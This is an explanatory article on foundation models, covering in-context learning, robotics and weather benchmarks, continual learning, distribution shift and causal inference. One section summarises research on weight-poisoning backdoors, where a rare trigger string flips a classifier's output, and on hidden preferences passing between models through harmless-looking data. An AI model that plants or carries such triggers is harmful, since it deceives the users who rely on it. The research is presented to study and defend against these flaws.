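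The remaining account is that attention can carry out a step of ordinary training inside the prompt. For instance, a prompt might contain two examples of an unknown rule y = wx, where x = 1 gives 2 and x = 2 gives 4. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.2, sets w to 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The same prediction can be written as 0.2 × [2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)], which weights each example's answer by how well its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer does that calculation. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on many similar problems and found that its predictions closely matched those of gradient descent.

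It is less clear that language models do this. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues pointed out in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that a gradient step over a set of examples gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, while a language model's output depends on the order.

The forecast depends partly on whether a prompt can teach a model a task that pretraining didn't contain. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Allan Raventós and colleagues varied the number of distinct problems a small transformer saw in training. When it had seen only a few, it treated every new problem as one of them. When the number passed a threshold, it solved new problems nearly as well as the best general method. If language models behave the same way, broad pretraining teaches them how to learn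 new tasks as well as how to do the ones they were trained on. But the study tested only simple regression, which is very different from language.

### Robots

Robotics has both general models and systems trained for each task, and in 2026 the two came close to each other. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. On Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins in the right order with 96% success, though DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials. The model had a few weeks of further training, and a second model kept track of the overall job.

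Tsui, Fang and Hwu note in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) that models of this type usually need demonstrations of each task. They instead used an unmodified coding agent, which tries something, looks at the result and corrects it. Artificial Analysis tested the same idea on a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra played a melody on a toy piano successfully in every episode of that task. Across all the models, though, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

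The 96% comes from a single rehearsed job and the 61% from ten jobs in unfamiliar rooms, so we can't conclude from them that the specialised model is better. RoboColiseum, a simulated contest described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, compares the two kinds of model directly. Four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model called Paimon at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it until the instruction mentioned the handles.

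A month later, general models had moved ahead on at least one ranking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every dedicated robot model. On real robots, the top language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the success rate could reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from.

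Playground also found that a language model's coding results mostly predict its skill with robots, but Astra scored far higher than its coding results predicted. Playground suggests that companies may have begun training their general models on robot tasks. If so, general models are outperforming specialized systems partly because they also receive task-specific training, so their success doesn't show that such training is unnecessary.

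Language models and robot controllers can also work together. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Controllers are also becoming more general. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its small on-device model can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. For a factory that repeats one movement all day, a fast, cheap controller has obvious advantages over a language model that needs half an hour of processing.

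### Weather and tables

Specialised systems are ahead in weather forecasting. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), by Remi Lam and colleagues, describes DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the next six hours, then repeats the process to forecast further ahead. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that a newer DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts are as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

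Text contains very little information about tomorrow's air pressure over the Atlantic, so a language model has no comparable source of skill. The foundation-model approach still works within weather and climate modelling. Microsoft's Aurora, from *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar and colleagues, 2025), was trained on a broad mix of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones.

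General models came later to tables of numbers and categories, such as a bank's loan records. For years, analysts usually trained a new set of decision trees on each table. TabPFN uses in-context learning instead. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues trained a transformer on about 100 million artificial tables. The user's prompt is a new table with some answers missing, and the model fills them in. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. Its successor, TabPFN-2.5, beat untuned XGBoost, a popular tree method, on every small and medium-sized classification table in its developers' tests and on 87% of larger ones with up to 100,000 rows.

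TabPFN is general across tables, but it can't do other tasks such as reading a sentence. In all three fields, models trained for a single task have lost ground to general models, but these general models are of several different kinds. A language model can also run a weather model or TabPFN as a tool, so the user deals with one system while the specialised model still makes the prediction.

### When the prompt ends

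A model does not retain what it learns from a prompt once the prompt is gone. An agent that spends a day learning to use a company's software has to start over the next day. Researchers call the ability to keep learning while in use continual learning, and they are trying three main approaches to it.

The simplest way to give a model more memory is a longer prompt. GPT-3 accepted at most 2,048 tokens, and by 2024 some models accepted a million. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would still fill that in five days, and longer prompts take more computation to process. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) notes that models also tend to miss evidence far back in the prompt. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes how tasks that share a prompt can interfere with each other.

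Another is external memory, where the model writes notes and reads them back later, though this preserves only what it wrote down. The practice files in Artificial Analysis's robot test worked this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, playing unfamiliar games, selected which strategy notes to carry forward and invented a compact algebraic notation for them.

Developers can also update a model's parameters during use, which takes up no room in the prompt but can damage what the model learned earlier. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on twenty facts in sequence. The models recited newly stored facts easily but had more trouble using them, and training on varied examples helped more than repeating the same one.

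Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues directly compared prompts with updates in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026). They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing one code library and repairing queries to one database. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

| What the model keeps from earlier tasks | Average success |
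|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Parameter updates from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in the prompt | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Including past attempts in the prompt helped far more than updating the model with reinforcement learning. Combining the two added a gain that was small compared with the variation between runs, though reinforcement learning raised the average under all four rules tested for choosing which attempts to keep. With past attempts in the prompt, the model often submitted a database query without running it first, but after the updates it went back to checking.

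### Does continual learning need a new method?

In The Transcript Desk's interview, the host describes new companies, some started by people who left OpenAI, that are forming around continual learning because they believe reinforcement learning alone won't be enough. Pachocki said he was "a little confused" by this. To him, the appeal of language models since GPT-3 has been that they learn to learn in context, and the field has made the most progress on this so far by scaling pretraining and reinforcement learning. He expects more ideas to help but sees no need to change the overall approach.

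*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It tested eight methods for adapting an 8-billion-parameter model to a series of changes, and no method was best on all of them. When the subject changed from tool use to finance to biology, a method that rewrites the prompt gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain during biology. Self-distillation, in which an earlier version of the model acts as its teacher, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three subjects.

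The ranking changed when the task was to learn facts that had been updated on Wikipedia. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts now fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning did better on this task but failed at predicting share prices from company filings, where the feedback is noisy. The paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these conditions.

That conclusion conflicts less with the table above than it seems to. The prompt methods in this comparison kept revising one set of instructions, so learning about biology could overwrite the advice on finance. Mirtaheri and colleagues instead kept records of the earlier attempts, and their tasks all came from the same setting. Prompts seem to work well while the lessons fit and stay relevant, but badly when the model has to compress or replace those lessons.

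Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, which may be much better at using a long record. Pachocki's view is therefore still plausible for jobs that last days or weeks, but it is harder to defend for jobs that last years, unless notes turn out to be enough. A good test would put a leading model in one job for several months and measure whether it does better with notes or with parameter updates at the same cost. Updates also have practical drawbacks, since each customer needs a separate set of changed parameters, and the updated model is no longer quite the one that was tested for safety before release.

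### Flaws that pass to everything built on a model

The Stanford group that named foundation models warned that a flaw in one could spread to everything built on it. Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig showed how in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). They altered a pretrained model so that a rare string of letters would control its answer, then fine-tuned it on clean data, as a user would. The classifier sorted ordinary reviews normally, but when the string was added to a negative review, it labeled the review positive almost every time. The restaurant chain could check its own 2,000 reviews carefully and still miss the flaw, because it would be in the pretrained model.

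A model can also pass on flaws through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference transferred only when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model, as is usual when a developer trains new models on the output of its old ones.

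Organizations that share a model are also more likely to make the same mistakes. If three employers screen applicants with independent systems that each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates, one good candidate in a thousand is rejected by all three. If the employers all use the same model in the same way, that figure can rise to one in ten. Using models from different companies only partly helps, because their errors also overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

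## Do models still work when conditions differ from their training data?

Developers can't test a general model in every setting where people will use it. Its training examples, inputs x paired with correct answers y, come from a probability distribution P(x, y), while the cases it handles in use come from Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. P(x, y) can be factored as P(x) × P(y|x) or as P(y) × P(x|y), and researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

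In covariate shift, only P(x) changes. If the restaurant chain from earlier opens branches in Scotland, its reviews will include words that were rare in the classifier's training data, but the rule that links a review to a mood stays the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, the chain might start labelling reviews that praise the food but complain about the price as unhappy. No amount of the old training data can reveal the new label.

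In label shift, only P(y) changes. Suppose "slow" appears in 40% of unhappy reviews and 10% of happy ones, and 10% of reviews are unhappy. A review containing "slow" then has a 31% chance of being unhappy (0.04/0.13). If a bad chef raises the share of unhappy reviews to 50%, that chance rises to 80% (0.20/0.25). A classifier that learned the old figure will keep labelling such reviews "happy".

### Cows on grass

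Distribution shift does the most damage when a model relies on a clue that happens to work in the training data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cows on pasture and camels on sand, which then classifies any animal on grass as a cow.

Suppose half the training photographs show cows and half show camels. The background matches the animal in 95% of them, but the animal's shape identifies it correctly in only 90%, because some animals are partly hidden. If the two clues err independently, the best classifier weights each by its log-odds, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the shape. The classifier therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, so it makes the same predictions as it would from the background alone. It scores 95% on new photographs from the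 same source.

A zoo keeps its camels on grass and its cows in a sandy yard, so only 20% of its photographs show an animal against its usual background. The classifier relies on background, so it now scores 20%, far worse than guessing. A classifier that used shape would have scored 90%, but nothing in ordinary training favored shape over background.

Suppose the developer adds photographs from many more places, and the background matches in only 70% of the larger set. The background's weight falls to ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. The classifier now follows shape whenever the two clues disagree, so it scores 90% at the zoo as well. The developer fixed the problem with the same algorithm by adding data in which the misleading clue fails often enough.

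### Hospitals, camera traps and sketches

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real applications. In one, a model detects tumours in images of breast tissue. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the hospitals in its training data, but 70.3% on images from a hospital outside the training data, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently. In another, a model identifies the animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Its score, which gives every species equal weight, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 when the cameras were in new places.

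Koh and colleagues tested whether a model scores lower in a new place only because the task is harder there. Wheat, for instance, grows more densely in some regions, which makes the individual heads harder to pick out. They trained a second model partly on images from the test region. It scored 63.3% there, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without them, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower score.

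*WILDS* selected datasets on which performance dropped a lot and left out some real shifts that did little harm, such as object recognition in driving scenes from different locations. It is therefore good evidence that distribution shift can cause serious failures, but it can't show how often they occur.

Researchers had by then proposed dozens of training methods to deal with the problem. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, looks for clues that relate to the answer in the same way in every training environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) confirms that it cannot tell these clues from others if the environments are statistically identical. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error. They built a testbed called DomainBed from seven image datasets. In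 each dataset they hid one domain, such as sketches, trained on the others, such as photographs and cartoons, and then tested on the hidden one. Repeating this for every domain, method and setting meant training 45,900 networks.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains, compared with 67.2% for the best special method and 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation. Earlier papers had reported larger gains mostly because they evaluated methods inconsistently, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). On the tissue images in *WILDS*, all three special methods that Koh and colleagues tried did worse than ordinary training. But on a dataset of online comments, one of them raised accuracy for the worst-served demographic group from 56% to 70% by concentrating on whichever group had the largest errors.

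Ordinary training may still cope poorly with distribution shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether it matches the alternatives because no method could do better or because they all do badly.

### Accuracy on the line

Improving ordinary models has helped more reliably than using methods designed to handle shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. With both axes rescaled to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a remake of its test set, accuracy on the original explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the remake. Neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line, and training a model on more data of the same kind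 moved it further up the line.

This is encouraging for anyone who expects progress from scale, because a developer who improves ordinary accuracy also improves accuracy under shift. The tissue images were an exception. Among models that were right 95% of the time on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than chance. A developer could not tell from accuracy at the familiar hospitals alone which of these models to deploy.

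OpenAI's CLIP was the first model to rise well above the line. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes, it learned from a very large set of images and text (400 million pairs from the web). To classify a picture, it picks the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a cow". Researchers measure how far a model is above the line by its effective robustness:

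ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_familiar)

Here acc_familiar and acc_shifted are the model's accuracies on familiar and shifted data, and β is the line fitted to earlier models. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points on the remade test set, while CLIP lost about 6. If a model scores 75% on the original test set and 69% on the remake, where the line predicts 63%, its effective robustness is 6 points. Across seven natural shifts, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between familiar and shifted accuracy.

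Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including its use of captions instead of labels. To test the effect of captions, they found the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the captions and another on the usual labels. The model trained on captions was no more robust. The size of the training set couldn't be the cause either, because extra data of the same kind only moves a model along the line. Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of CLIP's images accounted for almost all of its robustness, much as photographs from more places fixed the cow classifier.

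### What averages hide

Later work has found a weakness in the evidence from accuracy on the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. Models with higher accuracy on familiar X-rays tended to do better on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 of the new X-rays, about three-quarters of the total, those models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60.

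A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a test has 75 common cases and 25 others. Model A gets 45 of the common cases and 5 of the others right, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Model B gets 42 of the common cases and 20 of the others right, for 62%. B is more accurate overall even though it does worse on the common cases, which make up three-quarters of the test.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images that would reverse the trend, so they guarded against a fluke by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another. The size of the problem varies a lot. In a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly reversed trend was only 6% of the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also reverse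 the trend.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that many popular tests don't include the harmful kind of shift. In the cow example, they test the classifier in a new pasture but never in the zoo. If so, ordinary training looks strong partly because these tests leave out the shifts it handles badly.

### More general, or just more familiar?

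Diverse training data may make a model robust by teaching it features that work anywhere, or only by bringing more of the world inside the training distribution. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for the second explanation, arguing that training on the web "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation. Researchers had treated sketches and paintings as unfamiliar to CLIP because they were unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found at least 16 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures in a web-scale collection of 200 million images. When they trained CLIP on 57 million ordinary photographs and nothing else, it did noticeably worse on drawings.

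"Illusion" is too strong a word for someone who wants to sort sketches, since the model does sort them. The distinction matters for conditions that the web doesn't contain, where the evidence is mixed. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which kinds of picture and object the model saw. Training on more varied kinds of picture helped the model handle new kinds. Yet a model that had seen sketches of some objects wasn't always better at recognising sketches of others. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in its training data. CLIP could handle them, and its success depended on how often it had seen each concept separately.

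*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six kinds of image distortion that were unlikely to appear on the web. These were hard for the models of the time, including GPT-4o, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers, who used to be clearly ahead. But *OODBench* (2026) reports that every vision-language model it tested did much worse on its set of hard, unusual images than on ordinary ones, and suggests that making models larger won't automatically fix this.

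Models probably generalise beyond what they have seen, mainly by recombining pieces they have seen often. If so, broad training produces more than memorisation, but models will still be weak where the pieces themselves are rare.

### Altered problems and unfamiliar games

Language models can also rely on patterns that no longer hold, as in the example of the cow on sand. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five, presumably because numbers in such problems nearly always matter. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) set a harder test by changing competition problems slightly so that the usual method no longer worked. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini dropped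 by about 16%, and models often applied the familiar method anyway.

Those models are now several generations old. A more current test is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks designed to measure how well a system learns something new. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions it needs. These are some of the 2026 results that ARC Prize lists:

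| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra's result depended heavily on memory. In the standard setup, where a model can keep only the notes it writes for itself, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. When the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. ARC Prize began reporting both setups only with these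 results, so the table probably overstates the improvement between July and September. People are still far cheaper, at about $13 per game attempted.

The smaller models' scores in the table show the risk of reading too much into any one format. Inkling 2 Small solves nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and most of the ARC-AGI-2 ones but can hardly play the games. Skill at inferring rules from grids evidently doesn't guarantee skill at discovering rules by experiment, though the games may also be harder. ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score on its games as proof of general intelligence, because they have fixed rules and definite goals.

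### Proofs that no one had written

Benchmark designers can never be quite sure what a model has practised on. Open mathematical problems avoid this difficulty because nobody had the answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof passed several independent checks. Alpöge guided the approach to that proof, whereas in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal model found the core of an algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes a basic assumption of computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

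These results are part of a much broader wave. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematicians' papers and found that 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the previous 33 years. Among the top 300 problems, a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples, which take persistence more than understanding to find, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

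The proofs surely recombine concepts and techniques from the existing literature, but so do human proofs, and Bengio explained people's ability to handle new situations by this same recombining of old knowledge. The mathematical results therefore show that models can succeed on more than close copies of their training data. Models may still need to have seen the concepts and techniques they combine many times, since mathematics is among the best-documented subjects.

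### A closed freeway

In the same month, three Waymo driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, something most human drivers easily avoid, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another tried to get past police who were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Its cars kept running on city streets.

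Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but they didn't solve the problem. We would expect this if each fix covered only the kinds of closures the company had already seen and later ones looked different. But the cars may instead have recognised the closures and planned a bad route.

In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). As with the chest X-rays, the average can be good even when one group of cases goes badly. Rare cases are also hard to learn from, because a situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have come up only about three times in all that driving.

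AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still drive into roadworks, partly because different systems do the two jobs. Language models produced the proofs, while Waymo's cars use software trained for driving. But a language model driving a car would lose most of the advantages it has in mathematics, where it can try repeatedly and a proof checker discards the failures without harm. If a model finds a valid proof on 1% of its attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. A car gets only one attempt at each road closure, so if it handles 99% of them correctly, it will still drive into about five out of 500.

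Mathematics is also free of concept shift. A step that is valid in one proof is valid in every other, so a model can practise on millions of problems and the valid steps it learns will still hold in new ones. On a road, a car may nearly always continue in its lane, but not when patrol cars are parked across it. Developers can simulate unusual roads, but only those they think of, and a simulation can't confirm that a real construction crew would behave the same way.

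A self-driving car doesn't have to handle every unfamiliar situation if it can detect that a situation is unfamiliar and stop. In a city, it can often pull over and wait for help. On a freeway, stopping in a live lane is dangerous, so the car has to handle more unfamiliar situations correctly the first time.

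## Do AI systems need to learn cause and effect, and do they?

One explanation for failures in unfamiliar conditions is that models learn which things occur together without learning what causes what. This idea is the starting point for Bengio's programme and for the work of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation. Pearl argued that a system learning only from observed data can't reason about actions, whatever its training objective.

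### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of each. Association is about what one observation tells us about another, such as open umbrellas suggesting rain. Intervention is about the effects of actions. For example, closing the umbrellas won't stop the rain. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a patient with heart failure would have avoided it by starting to exercise a year earlier.

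Suppose the restaurant chain from earlier wants to know whether a free dessert makes customers happier. Waiters offer one mostly when the kitchen has made a mistake, as in these 1,000 visits:

| Meal | Free dessert | Visits | Happy reviews | Share happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went wrong | Yes | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Went wrong | No | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Went well | Yes | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Went well | No | 760 | 684 | 90% |

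Of the 200 customers who got a dessert, 59% left a happy review, compared with 87% of the 800 who didn't get one. Yet dessert goes with a higher share of happy reviews both after a bad meal and after a good one. The kitchen's mistakes are a confounder because they make a dessert more likely and a happy review less likely.

Pearl's do-operator keeps the two comparisons apart. P(y|x) is the probability of y in the cases where x happened, while P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if someone makes x happen in every case. If z is whether the meal went wrong, and nothing else affects both the dessert and the review, then:

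P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) × P(z|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) × P(z)

Only the last factor differs. Among customers who got a dessert, 80% had a bad meal. If the chain gives everyone a dessert, 20% of them had a bad meal, the same as for all visits. The probability of a happy review is then 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 86%. If the chain gives nobody a dessert, it is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 78%. So the dessert raises the share of happy reviews by 8 percentage points, even though happy reviews are 28 points less common among customers who got one.

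If the records left out the kitchen's mistakes, more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the answer. The chain could instead toss a coin at each table to decide whether it gets a dessert. The toss doesn't depend on what happens in the kitchen, so comparing tables that got a dessert with tables that didn't would give the right effect.

Even a perfect experiment leaves counterfactual questions open. A restaurant chain might want to know whether a dessert would have pleased a customer who had a bad meal, got no dessert and was unhappy. In an experiment, 30 of every 100 customers with bad meals are happy without a dessert, and 50 of every 100 are happy with one. If a dessert never makes anyone unhappy, it would have pleased 20 of the 70 unhappy customers, or 29%. But if it annoys the 30 who would have been happy without it, it would have pleased 50 of the other 70, or 71%. Both explanations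 fit the results. To choose between them, the chain needs a structural causal model, which specifies how each outcome depends on its causes and on unobserved differences between cases.

### Why causes should survive a change of conditions

An intervention is also a distribution shift. If the chain starts giving everyone a dessert, a model that learned the 59% figure will be off by 27 points, while one that learned how meals and desserts each affect customers will still be right.

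Bengio argues that a change usually leaves most mechanisms intact. Schölkopf and colleagues, including Bengio, illustrate this with data from weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have stations at different heights, so the mix of altitudes and temperatures differs between them. But temperature depends on altitude in nearly the same way in both, so a model that predicts temperature from altitude should transfer. A model that predicts altitude from temperature should transfer less well, because the best guess depends partly on how many high stations a country has.

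Causal direction therefore affects what a model can reuse. In the earlier bad-chef example, a customer's mood causes the word "slow" to appear in a review, so a model that represents this direction can correct its predictions using only the new share of unhappy customers.

The same reasoning implies that self-training on unlabelled inputs can help when the label causes the input. It shouldn't help when the input causes the label, because the mix of inputs then carries no information about the mechanism that turns them into labels. Schölkopf and colleagues cite experiments that support this prediction. The success of pseudo-labels on handwritten digits also fits it, since a person's decision to write a 7 causes the picture.

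### Finding causes in raw data

The variables in the weather example are already named, but a photograph consists of pixels, which don't cause one another. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover the underlying variables, such as the objects in a scene and the lighting, along with the mechanisms that connect them. In the design Schölkopf and colleagues describe, one network compresses an image into a few numbers, a causal model relates those numbers to each other, and another network reconstructs the image from them.

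A network can redraw pictures well from the wrong numbers. Suppose every picture shows a ball under a lamp, and the ball's position p and the lamp's brightness b vary independently and follow the same bell curve. The network could store p and b, or it could store (p + b)/√2 and (p − b)/√2, which are also independent, follow the same bell curve and contain everything needed to redraw the picture. Nothing in the pictures favours the first pair. But moving the ball changes only p in the first pair, while it changes both numbers in the second.

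If the training data contains pictures from before and after a change, the network can use that difference by looking for the representation in which the fewest numbers change. Schölkopf and colleagues report a proof that this is enough in theory, given suitable data. The variables a model can separate still depend on which changes appear in its training data.

The direction of causation is similarly hard to determine. In Europe, countries with more storks have more births. That correlation alone is consistent with storks bringing babies, babies attracting storks, or economic development affecting both. Data on a third variable can sometimes reveal the direction. If rain and sprinkler use are unrelated to each other but both correlate with wet grass, then both must cause the wetness, barring hidden variables and coincidences. Assumptions about the form of the relationship can also reveal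 the direction. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledged that researchers often lacked scalable methods, even for the cases they understood.

### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues tried to get the benefits of causality without drawing a causal graph. They reasoned that an effect depends on its causes in the same way everywhere, so a model should rely on relationships that hold in several training environments.

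One of their examples works for a restaurant. Bookings determine the number of meals served, and meals determine the number of dirty plates, with some noise at each step. With each number measured as a difference from its average:

X₁ (bookings) has variance σ²

Y (meals) = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ (plates) = Y + noise with variance 1

The model has to estimate the number of meals. The best estimate from plates alone is 0.952X₂ in a branch where σ² is 10 and 0.976X₂ in one where σ² is 20. The best estimate from bookings alone is X₁ in both branches, so only the relationship with the cause is invariant.

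The method learns a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w that turns the representation into a prediction. It minimises the total error over the environments, Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment e. This problem is very hard to solve directly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

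The slope measures how quickly the error in one environment changes when every prediction is scaled slightly up or down, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the model uses the compromise 0.964X₂, scaling its predictions down would reduce the error in the first branch, and scaling them up would reduce it in the second. Both slopes are therefore non-zero, so the penalty is positive. If the model uses X₁ instead, both slopes are zero and there is no penalty.

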